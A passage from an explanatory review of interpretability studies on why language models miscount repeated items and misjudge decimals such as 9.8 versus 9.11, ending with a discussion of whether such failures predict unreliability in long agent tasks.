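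Setting the output of the MLP at layer 14 to zero can change the model's answer but never corrects a wrong one, which suggests that the MLP is not the only cause of the miscounting. With ten apples, the model still answers 8. With 12 or 15 apples it answers 16, and with eight, which it normally counts correctly, it answers 7.

Llama-3.2-3B provides better evidence that a late component can block a nearly correct count. It answers 14 for ten apples, but the lens ranks 10 first at layers 24 and 25, and the MLP at layer 26 moves 14 back to first place. Setting that MLP's output to zero leaves the answer at 14. Replacing it with its average over lists of different words changes the answers for 10, 11 and 12 apples to 11, 11 and 13. These are all within one of the correct count, whereas the intact model answers 14 for all three. However, the lens also ranks 10 first before layer 26 for all three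 lengths, so it is right about ten apples partly by luck.

Llama-3.2-3B gives the right answer when the words are separated by commas instead of spaces. The change also switches the MLP at layer 26 from favouring 14 to favouring 10. Commas don't help Llama-3.2-1B, which still answers 8. Qwen2.5-1.5B also answers 8, and the paper's main results show that commas fix its count, but an appendix reports that no separator does.

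The kind of item matters too. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when counting ten repetitions of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but correctly counts ten repetitions of the digit 1 or 0. This suggests that the error does not come from a general inability to keep track of ten things.

### Different models, different mistakes

A mechanism found in one small model may be specific to that model, so Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven larger models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The table compares lists of common words with lists of random strings, such as short runs of consonants and digits. The last column shows how often a probe recovered the true count when the model miscounted a list of common words.

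| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical wrong answer | True count recovered by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | slightly too high | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | a nearby even number | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | a nearby even number | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | a nearby even number | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | too low | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | a nearby even number | 90% |
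| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | one of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |

Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though random strings take up more tokens. This is evidence against the tokenization explanation. But random strings are easier to tell apart than common words, which may help a model track its position, so the result doesn't rule out other problems with the input.

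The probe results are more convincing than those for ten apples because they come from 520 prompts per model and include better controls. Probes fitted to shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common true count among the errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time.

Ait Hou and colleagues also trained probes to recover the number that the model gave. When the model was wrong, these probes succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time, less often than the probes for the true count. But the final-layer state at that position determines at least the first digit of the model's answer, so it must contain information about the wrong answer too. A probe's score therefore depends on how the network encodes a number as well as on whether it contains it, and the lower scores don't show that the wrong answer is less firmly present than the right one.

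The probes also worked only within the range of list lengths they were fitted on. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted one on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it estimated about 10 every time and was never right. When they instead left a single length between 11 and 14 out of the fitting data, the probe got that length right more than 70% of the time.

A further experiment tested a repair for the error that Qwen and Gemma seem to share. For a list of eleven items, Qwen2.5-32B usually answers 12. After the first digit, it assigns a probability of 89% to "2" and 11% to "1". The repair reverses and halves the output of one late MLP. It fixed 20% of the odd-length failures in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. Even in Qwen, it fixed 84 cases and broke 182. If the MLP were simply blocking a correct count, reversing its output should not have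 broken so many correct answers.

Training offers a partial clue to where these errors come from. Before chat training, Qwen2.5-32B already scored 47 percentage points lower on odd lengths than on even ones for the longer lists of common words, and chat training widened the gap to 77 points. A search for training text that would explain OLMo's most common wrong answers found none.

Video models show a similar gap between probe and answer. In *RepProbe* (2026), a probe on the final state of the model Cosmos-Reason2 estimated how many times an action occurred. The probe's average error was 1.42 repetitions smaller than that of the model's own answers, which clustered around a few numbers regardless of the true count.

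### Shortcuts that make a probe look good

A probe can predict how many times a letter appears in a word even if the model contains no such count. Words with three e's tend to be long, for example, so a probe that detects long words will often guess a high count correctly. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by comparing each probe with a baseline that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contains.

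On an ordinary letter-counting task, the probe beat this baseline in only two of the 16 models. The researchers traced this to the words they had chosen. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 31% of the time, and guessing from word length alone would have been right 44% of the time. They rebuilt the task so that length gave no information about the answer, but the baseline still reached 61%. The queried letter still hinted at the answer, since about half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about the letter e, and a word with no repeated letters could only have the answer 1.

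They then removed these clues as well, which lowered the baseline to 40%. The probe now beat the baseline in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points, so most of the models contain some information about letter counts beyond what the clues provide. But about half of this signal remained when the prompt mentioned the word and the letter without asking for a count. Some of what a probe finds may therefore be stored knowledge about the word's spelling, with no counting involved.

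These results bear on *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which Acharya and colleagues criticise for leaving out control tasks. That study used a separate probe for each letter, so the probes could not have used the queried letter as a clue, but it did not control for word length. Its probe accuracies of over 80% are probably inflated, though nobody knows by how much. On the rebuilt counting tasks, probes beat the models' own answers by only about 10 to 15 percentage points.

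Even that comparison favours the probe, because researchers fitted it on hundreds of examples with the right answers, while the model had three examples in its prompt. The extra training may explain part of the gap.

### Whether the model uses the count that the probe finds

Even a probe without shortcuts shows only that a count is readable. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that the model stores the count in a form that its output layer can't use. The output layer computes the logit of each token k as

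z(k) = u(k) · h

where u(k) is a fixed vector for that token. If the direction that encodes the count is at a right angle to u(k), then moving h along it doesn't change the logit of k at all. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, Garcia found that probes could read the count almost perfectly, but the cosine of the angle between the count direction and the vectors for number tokens was at most 0.032, where zero is a right angle. Two random directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles too. The count direction was therefore about as unrelated to the output as a random one, whereas a direction for something the model does express was noticeably better aligned.

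Unlike Venkatesh's account, this one doesn't require a component that overwrites the count. Garcia tested it by retraining only the output vectors for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B. When the model could choose only among those nine digits, its accuracy on questions such as how many cats appear in a passage rose from 14% to 61%. When it could write freely, its accuracy fell from 7% to 0%, so the output vectors were not the only problem. Retraining parts of the attention layers raised accuracy in free writing to 83%. But that procedure trains the model on counting problems, so it may have taught the model a new way to count instead of letting it output a count it already had.

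Dai and Fan tested more directly whether models use the readable count. They studied six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on rows of identical items. Within each model's counting capacity, probes could read the count at every depth tested. After rounding, the best readings from early layers were exactly right 69% to 96% of the time, but accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer.

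They then moved the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt along the probe's direction, so that the probe read a different count. If the model used this count, its answer should have changed. The answer stayed the same in almost all of about 1,500 trials, which included control edits. The exceptions came from one model, where extreme edits sometimes pushed the answer to a single fixed value.

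Copying the entire final-layer state from another prompt changed the answer in all 20 trials for each model. The answer still changed when Dai and Fan set the probe's number back to its original value. Only 3% to 9% of the difference between two such states lies along the probe's direction, and the answer evidently depends on the rest. At the point where the model answers, the number the probe finds is more like a by-product than the source of the answer.

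Earlier in the network, the count does affect the answer. When Dai and Fan shifted the count at all the item positions, starting from a middle layer, the answer moved in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item they shifted it by. Random changes of the same size had little effect at most of these layers. The shift had no effect on the other three models, perhaps because they use the count at layers Dai and Fan didn't test.

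A further experiment transplanted a running count from one row to another. For example, a model reads a row of 20 items, the researchers replace its internal states for the last few items with those from a row of 30, and the model then reads five more items. It should answer 25 if it rereads the text and 35 if it continues from the transplanted states. When the researchers replaced the states for eight items, gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the answer expected from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases. With slightly different settings, Gemma 4 26B did so in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Writing a row's own states back into it left the answers unchanged. These three models therefore keep a running count of some kind that affects the answer.

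In five of the six models, the probe's reading at the earliest layer still rose with the number of items beyond the counting capacity, but only a third to a half as fast as it did within that capacity. At the last layer, the reading fell as the true number rose. No layer's probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, and the models' own answers were right slightly more often than the probes. For long rows, there is thus no sign of an exact count that the model fails to report, only a rough indication of size.

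Dai and Fan also found a reason to be cautious about locating the failure in late layers. When the same models copied a number from the prompt or looked one up in a short list, the answer also reached its final form late in the network. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, this happened at layer 68 for counting and copying, and at layer 65 for looking up. If every numerical answer takes shape at that depth, a wrong one will too, whether or not anything there suppresses the right one.

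### Small models and immediate answers

All these studies of failure used open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run the same experiments on GPT-6 or Gemini 4 because their weights are not public. Larger models also don't always behave like smaller ones in the same family. Gemma 2 9B gives the same mid-sized answer for longer lists, while the larger Gemma tends to give even numbers.

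Most of the experiments also made the model answer immediately. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked three of their models to list the items before giving a total, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%, even for OLMo, which normally got fewer than a third of the common-word lists right. The internal measurements therefore explain errors in quick answers. A model that writes out its working uses that text to count, and can make mistakes there for other reasons. Among the six models Dai and Fan tested, reasoning more than doubled the counting capacity of one and lowered that of another by 40%.

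### A counter that works

Language models also count without anyone asking them to. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Anthropic's researchers could study this commercial model because they have access to its weights.

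The model performs the task in roughly four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line. They start from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
2. The model makes a similar estimate of the width of earlier lines.
3. Other attention heads compare the two estimates to work out how much room is left. Each head is most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they cover the whole range.
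4. Near the output, the model compares the remaining room with the length of the word it would otherwise write next. If the word is too long, it starts a new line.

A linear probe reads the character count with an R² of 0.985 after the second of these layers. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the model still stores the count along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, not along a straight line. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large numbers. They first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone but made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. A good probe score for letter counts in other models could mislead in the same way.

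This count controls the output, unlike the one Dai and Fan edited at the last token. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where a line should end and had little effect elsewhere. In one example, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. When the researchers replaced the internal count with one from a shorter or longer line, the model changed where it broke the line.

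Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers cause new errors. Some of the attention heads that count characters also respond to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. They predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary text would disrupt the count, and it did. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, but a few, mostly ones common in code, badly disrupted the line breaks. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to cause more disruption.

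This counter is approximate. Probes trained to identify the exact character count were typically off by about five. That is often good enough for line breaks, where a small error matters only if the next word barely fits, but it would be useless for counting the e's in "seventeen". Training text also gives a model constant practice at line breaks, since every wrapped line shows whether its prediction was right. Questions about how many identical words appear in a row are much rarer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tasks a model performs well and often meets in training are the ones with clear internal mechanisms. If so, the messy results for miscounting may reflect the lack of any single mechanism for the task. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, reports that size alone is not enough even for line breaks.

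### How the counting failures do on the five tests

Counting failures are clearly repeatable. Ait Hou and colleagues found the same kinds of error across hundreds of different lists. Venkatesh's ten identical runs add no further evidence, because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

Rewording the question changes some of these results but not others. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B kept their preference for even numbers under three other phrasings, and also when asked how many arguments to pass to a piece of software. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 for ten apples under only one of five phrasings. Two of the others produced 8, and two produced the correct answer. That model may systematically miscount repeated words, but the specific answer 14 looks more like a quirk.

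Models from several companies miscount short lists. Their wrong answers differ, and the repair works a little in Qwen but hardly at all in Gemma, which suggests that the causes differ between models.

Researchers have only partly identified what inside the network makes models miscount. Dai and Fan found states that carry a running count in three models, which helps explain how those models count but not why they eventually fail. Venkatesh found an MLP that pushes Llama-3.2-3B toward a wrong answer. No one has yet found a component whose removal makes a model count reliably.

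The internal explanations have been least reliable at predicting new cases. Venkatesh expected any separator other than a space to prevent the error on repeated words, but line breaks and vertical bars did so in only one of the three models that had failed, Llama-3.2-3B. Ait Hou and colleagues predicted that their repair would do almost nothing for Mistral Small, whose wrong answers were spread over many numbers, but it fixed 28% of that model's failures, more than in either Qwen model. Miscounting is regular enough in several of these models to be considered a systematic flaw, but their past answers still predict it better than the internal explanations do.

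## Evidence from inside the network on why 9.11 is judged larger than 9.8

A person can compare 9.8 and 9.11 by looking only at the first digit after each decimal point. The task needs no running count, so whatever makes models miscount long rows is unlikely to be why they judge 9.11 larger.

After GPT-4o failed this kind of question in 2024, people proposed several causes. The simplest is that models read the digits after the point as a whole number, and 11 is more than 8. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes this to the tokenizer, which often encodes the 11 in 9.11 as a single token, like the 8 in 9.8. Other explanations point to texts in which 9.11 comes after 9.8, such as software version numbers, dates (11 September is later than 8 September) and Bible verses (9:11 follows 9:8). Another possibility is that networks store numbers digit by digit instead of as quantities.

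These explanations all predict that the model will judge 9.11 larger than 9.8, so repeating the question can't distinguish between them. Researchers have to look inside the network or test other numbers.

### Neurons for Bible verses and 11 September

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studied the error in October 2024 with Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are active on a prompt. The model has about 459,000 neurons, each of which is one of the values in an MLP's hidden layer. To make the neurons interpretable, Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a language model to describe in words what each one responds to (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). On automated measures, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

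Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* lists the decimal error among the puzzles the team investigated with Monitor. Many of the neurons active on the question had descriptions about Bible verses or the 11 September attacks. Suppressing the verse neurons raised the model's accuracy at comparing numbers by 21 percentage points. Sandoval's *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes the result as a 21% reduction in the error rate, which would be a smaller effect. If the model had started with half its answers wrong, a 21-point gain in accuracy would leave 29% wrong, while a 21% reduction in errors would leave about 40% wrong.

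The change in accuracy is evidence that these neurons contribute to the error, but it doesn't show that the model mistakes 9.11 for a Bible verse. A neuron's description is a summary of the kinds of text that activate it, and a neuron that responds to any two numbers joined by a punctuation mark would respond to verses, dates and decimals.

Sandoval used Monitor to find neurons that fire on "9.11" and compared their activity on a prompt the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong. The activity was nearly the same, with the most active neuron at 1.68 on the first prompt and 1.80 on the second. Pushing eight such neurons towards their values in the correct run never fixed the answer. If associations with verses or dates were the whole cause, those associations should be clearly weaker when the model is right.

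A user commenting on *Introducing Transluce* reported a similar fix for a spelling question. Llama said that "berry" contains no r's, but correctly answered two after the user suppressed neurons related to currency and Indian cities. The fix apparently worked because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The user described only this one prompt and didn't say whether the change helped or harmed answers about other words.

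### Digits and quantities inside the network

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got a single digit wrong. If a network stored numbers as positions on a line, small disturbances would produce answers close to the right one, such as 831 or 834 instead of 833. The model also compared whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. A model that compared rough quantities should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds differed.

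Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit from the residual stream. For a digit d, two weighted sums of the numbers in the stream had to give the point

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

The probes place the ten digits around a circle like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. On numbers left out of training, they recovered all of a number's digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that instead placed whole numbers up to 2,000 on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

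To test whether the model uses these digits, researchers gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds or subtracts five. Changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave the exact intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement, and came close in about half. The digits therefore affect the output, but the network probably holds the number in other forms too.

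Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, and storing digits separately doesn't by itself explain the decimal error. A network that did so could easily compare the tenths digits, 8 and 1, and answer correctly. The error might come from Llama's single token for 11. If the network stores that token as the whole number eleven, with a 1 in the tens place, it will treat the 11 in 9.11 as larger than the 8 in 9.8. The digit-by-digit explanation would then be a more detailed version of the whole-number one. Sandoval cites Levy and Geva for the cause of the error but doesn't test whether the network stores the token this way.

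Networks also encode the approximate size of numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small open models which of two numbers was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. A linear probe could identify the larger number at least 93% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the models almost always named the second number, whichever was larger. The researchers acknowledge that the probes don't show what information a model uses.

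Such rough quantities would be little help with 9.8 and 9.11. When Yuchi and colleagues ranked numbers by the sizes their probes had read, the results were no better than chance if the base-2 logarithm of the ratio was below 0.2, which corresponds to a difference of about 15%. For this pair,

log₂(9.8 / 9.11) ≈ 0.11

If the same holds for small decimals, a model would need something more precise than a sense of size to compare them. But Yuchi and colleagues also mention that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, though they don't say whether the pairs included decimals of different lengths. One of their models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Transluce and Sandoval also studied.

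*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces how a model compares two numbers. The model stores each number's size along a separate direction in the residual stream. An attention head copies the first number's size, and neurons then combine the two sizes into a direction that represents the answer and affects the model's output. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), by contrast, finds that models calculate with separate circuits for different digit positions. Models may therefore compare numbers mainly by size and calculate mainly by digit, which would make digit-by-digit storage a less likely cause of the decimal error.

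### One question in three formats

Sandoval reports that the text around the question decides whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets it right:

| Format | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Question after "Q:", then "A:" | 100% |
| The model's official chat format | 95% |
| Question followed by "Answer:" | 0% |

The two numbers are the same in every format, so if these results are right, the way the tokenizer splits them can't be the whole cause.

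Each percentage comes from 1,000 greedy runs, which provide little more evidence than a single run, but the paper's confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% is calculated as if they were independent samples. With similar effort, Sandoval could have asked 1,440 different questions by taking each whole number from 1 to 20 and comparing every one-digit decimal ending from 2 to 9 with every two-digit ending from 11 to 19.

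The paper is also inconsistent about the formats. Its introduction reports a 100% error rate for the chat format, not 95%. More seriously, an appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that always works.

Sandoval did try five pairs of decimals. The table compares the model's answers in the question-and-answer format with the errors that three of the proposed causes would predict:

| Pair | Digits read as a whole number | Read as month and day | Link with 11 September | Llama's answer |
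|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | error | error | error | wrong |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | error | error | no error | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | error | error | no error | correct |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | error | error | no error | correct |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | error | no prediction | no error | correct |

None of the three causes fits all five answers. Reading the digits as whole numbers or treating the decimals as software versions should each produce five errors, but there were only two. Both wrong answers involve an 11 after the point, which could be a coincidence in such a small sample.

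Sandoval reports that the repair described below works on 80% of the pairs, given as four out of five in an appendix. But the paper's table shows that only two pairs needed repair, and that the repair worked on one of them, the pair 9.8 and 9.11.

### Repairing the answer at layer 10

To find the cause of the format effect, Sandoval copied internal states from the run that ended in "Answer:" into the question-and-answer run. Copying the whole state at later layers produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output at layer 10 of 32 produced the correct answer, but doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying the layer 10 attention output in the opposite direction produced the error.

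This result may be weaker evidence than it seems because both runs contain the same question, so the copied states might favour "9.8" without restoring the model's ability to compare the numbers. The paper also describes what was copied inconsistently, sometimes as attention patterns, which are only attention weights, and sometimes as attention outputs, which could carry over part of an answer.

A better test would copy states from a question in which the second number is larger, such as 9.08 and 9.11. If Llama then chose the second number for 9.8 and 9.11, the copied states would be carrying over the answer from the first question. If it correctly chose 9.8, copying the states would have fixed the comparison.

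A logit lens result in the paper has a similar weakness. At layer 25, the token "9" had a probability of 22% in the working format and 0.3% in the failing one. Sandoval treats "9" as the start of the correct answer, but "9.11" also starts with "9". The result shows that the model was closer to outputting a number in the working format, but it doesn't show which number.

### The claim about eight even-numbered heads

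Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads always repairs the answer, that copying seven or fewer never does, and that no set of odd-numbered heads works. Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison and suggests that transformers in general may be organised this way.

An attention head's number is only its position in a list. In Llama, swapping an even-numbered head with its odd-numbered neighbour, along with the matching weights, would leave the model's answers unchanged, so nothing in training distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones. If 16 of the 32 heads had specialised at random, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones would be about one in 601 million.

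The reported amount of testing is also hard to believe. Sandoval says that the experiment covered every combination of one to 16 heads, separately for even and odd heads, with 50 trials each:

2 × (2¹⁶ − 1) × 50 = 6,553,500 runs

The paper reports a total computing time of four to five hours on one graphics processor, running one prompt at a time. Finishing in that time would require more than 360 answers per second, far more than a model of this size can generate under those conditions.

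Other parts of the paper contradict the claim. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads and no smaller set works even partially, but according to a figure caption, each even-numbered head succeeds when used alone. An appendix on other models lists error rates of 95% and 5% from ten runs each, although ten runs can give only multiples of 10%.

A mistake in the code or the reporting seems much more likely than a hidden division between odd and even heads. Nobody appears to have published a replication, although the model is freely available and the three prompts would take minutes to try. The format effect is more believable, but it still needs an independent check. Venkatesh found that rewording a question changed how a related Llama model counted apples.

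### Whether finding an error makes it correctable

Even if we reliably know where an error arises, we might not know how to fix it. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar tested this on sign errors in longer calculations in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026). For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave 323 instead of 83 for the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix because it wrote one minus sign instead of a plus. The rest of its arithmetic was correct.

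Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five open models on determinants and integrals. They replayed each solution up to the sign being studied and used the logit lens to find the layer at which the chosen sign had its largest lead over the other. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, that layer was in the last quarter of the network. It was usually just as late for correct signs, so its location mostly shows where models produce signs, not why they choose the wrong one.

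Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted from the residual stream a direction associated with the sign. In Llama 3.3 70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new integrals, while subtracting random directions had no effect. Across all models and tasks, the success rate ranged from 4% to 93%. They had set their predictions and pass marks before examining the new cases, and 23 of 29 checks passed.

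The change had little effect on Phi-4, even though its errors were located just as clearly. About 15 of its layers contribute to the sign, and the chosen sign's logit was typically 17.8 higher than the alternative's. At a temperature of 1, the chosen sign is then about 54 million (e^17.8) times as probable as the alternative.

The high success rate in Llama isn't evidence of a general repair either. In one test, the change left all 72 correct plus signs intact but made some correct minus signs wrong, because it pushes the model towards plus whatever the right answer is. Anyone using it would already have to know which minus signs were wrong. Sandoval's repair may have the same limitation. To be useful, it would have to correct the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 without making the model choose 9.08 over 9.11.

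### Decimal errors in newer models

The problem persisted in models released after 2024. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a user reported on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT-5 fails a very simple math question*, that the model gave x = −0.2 instead of 0.8 for 5.10 + x = 5.9. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5 inside Microsoft 365 gave x = −0.21 instead of 0.79 for 10.9 = x + 10.11 in "Work" mode, and a different result in "Web" mode.

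Each wrong answer is one less than the correct answer to its equation. Subtracting the digits after the point as whole numbers would not produce this pattern, since 9 − 10 is −1 and 9 − 11 is −2. It seems more likely that the model subtracted the decimal parts correctly, then subtracted an extra 1 to make the result negative because it had judged the first number to be smaller. Two answers reported by users are too few to establish this, but it is easy to test on other equations.

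In another forum thread, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a user replied that GPT-5's chat model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. The added zero doesn't change the value, but it gives both numbers two digits after the point. This supports the whole-number explanation, since 90 is more than 11, but the model could also have trouble lining up decimals of different lengths.

Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a broad set of number tasks. All three were better at reading, converting and comparing numbers than at calculating, by an average of about 19 percentage points for numbers of ordinary length and 27 for longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also stayed at least 90% accurate when comparing decimals up to much greater lengths than the other two did. Ni takes this as a sign that tokenizers matter, but the models differ in many other ways.

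With more reasoning, Gemini 3's overall accuracy on long numbers rose from 63.4% to 85.0%, but its accuracy at ordinary lengths fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and it used about 21 times as many tokens. Ni says that leading models still often judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 but gives no error rate for that question. There also seems to be no published test of GPT-6 or Gemini 4 on short decimal comparisons, so it is unclear whether the newest models still make this mistake.

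### A quirk that rests on a weakness

The failure on 9.8 and 9.11 is probably a quirk on top of a more general weakness with decimals of different lengths. Models from at least two companies showed this weakness, in subtraction as well as comparison. Adding a zero could remove it. An association between 9.11 and September 11 doesn't explain errors on 5.10 or 10.11.

The numbers and formats that trigger the error seem much less regular. Llama got three similar pairs right, and an observer could not have predicted its success on 8.12 from its failure on 9.11. Associations with verses, dates and version numbers may decide the answer in some cases, which would fit Transluce's partial improvement. The error does not show a general inability to represent numbers, because small models can compare many numbers correctly and their internal states contain fairly accurate information about the numbers'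 size.

A test of this account would use three groups of several hundred pairs each. In the first group, the shorter decimal is larger, as with 9.8 and 9.11. The second repeats those pairs with a zero added to the shorter decimal, and the third contains pairs in which the longer decimal is larger. If unequal length is the problem, errors should be common across the first group and rare in the other two. If errors occur only with a few numbers, such as those ending in 11, the failure is specific to those numbers and does not reflect a broader weakness.

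## Whether failures on easy cases predict failures at real work

Hardly anyone needs a chatbot to count a row of letters or compare 9.8 with 9.11, so failures on such questions matter in practice mainly if they predict failures on other tasks, such as repairing software or handling a customer's refund. A correlation between the two kinds of failure is not enough to show this, because more capable models tend to do better at nearly everything. If two test scores each correlate with general capability at 0.9, they will correlate with each other at about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 even if nothing else connects them. An easy question is useful as a warning sign only if it improves on a prediction made from the model's general capability alone.

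A partial correlation tests this. It estimates how closely two scores, x and y, would still go together among models with the same general capability, z:

r(xy | z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

In the example, the top of the fraction is 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, so the easy test would add nothing.

### Counting capacity and the length of tasks

Dai and Fan compared counting capacity, the length of row a model can usually count exactly, with results on 66 public benchmarks. They measured general capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks.

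The link with tests of knowledge and coding was mostly weak. The correlation was 0.24 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 0.31 for SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software. It was 0.60 for GPQA Diamond, a science test, but general capability accounted for that. Three other benchmarks had the highest correlations:

| Benchmark | Correlation with counting capacity | After controlling for general capability |
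|---|---|---|
| Balrog (games) | 0.87 (16 models) | 0.07 (13 models) |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) | 0.80 (49 models) | 0.30 (43 models) |
| METR's time horizon | 0.83 (24 models) | 0.74 (24 models) |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Of the three measures, only time horizon remained strongly linked to counting after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability.

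Screening 66 benchmarks is likely to turn up a few high correlations by chance. Dai and Fan corrected for this, and the result remained significant (p < 0.004). But the sample was only 24 models, and the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.87.

It is less clear that counting capacity improves predictions. When Dai and Fan predicted the time horizons of models from companies they had left out of the fitting, the general index explained 81% of the variance, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. When they resampled the models to check how stable this gain was, the gain averaged six percentage points, with an interval from −24 to +30, so adding counting capacity might not help at all.

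Comparisons between individual models also show that the relation is loose. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lose count at almost the same length, 627 and 622 items, but their time horizons are 100 and 719 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max loses count after 43 items, but its time horizon is 224 minutes, more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.

Dai and Fan also tried a task that looks more like real work. A model reads where four objects are, followed by a list of swaps, and must say where one object ended up. If counting predicts long tasks because both require a model to track a changing situation, this test should predict them at least as well. Its correlation with the time horizon was only 0.44 without reasoning (14 models) and 0.39 with it (17 models). The samples are too small to rule the explanation out, but the results give it little support.

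Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, can also keep notes. In the swap task, reasoning raised the number of swaps a model could follow by a median factor of 4.6, but it left counting capacity almost unchanged. Dai and Fan acknowledge that it is therefore unclear why a limit on counting should matter to an agent. They suggest that an agent still has to take in all its notes at once at each step, but they haven't tested this. They also say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

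### How small errors add up, and what stops them

A common argument for taking easy failures seriously needs no correlation. Long tasks consist of many easy steps, so even a small error rate could ruin them. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the model would finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of finishing, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

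The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors fall at random, that each one spoils the result and that nobody corrects them. Real errors are often concentrated, as they are for the best models on Humanity's First Exam. Suppose a model gets 99% of all steps right, but all its errors occur in a tenth of its tasks. It then completes at least 90% of its tasks instead of 37%.

Checking helps just as much. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of error on each step, a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps, and the model redoes those with the same chance of error. The error rate per step falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. Software work suits this method because a crash or failed test shows that something is wrong.

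Retrying works only if the second attempt can turn out differently. A model that misreads a certain kind of picture because of a systematic flaw will probably misread it again, and a check by the same model may miss the error for the same reason. A different method, such as running code to count letters, is more useful than retrying or self-checking. A failure on an easy case is therefore most worrying in long tasks when it recurs on every attempt and produces no error message.

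### How dependable agents are

In Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a team at Princeton University measured dependability separately from average success. They adapted ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures are costly, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
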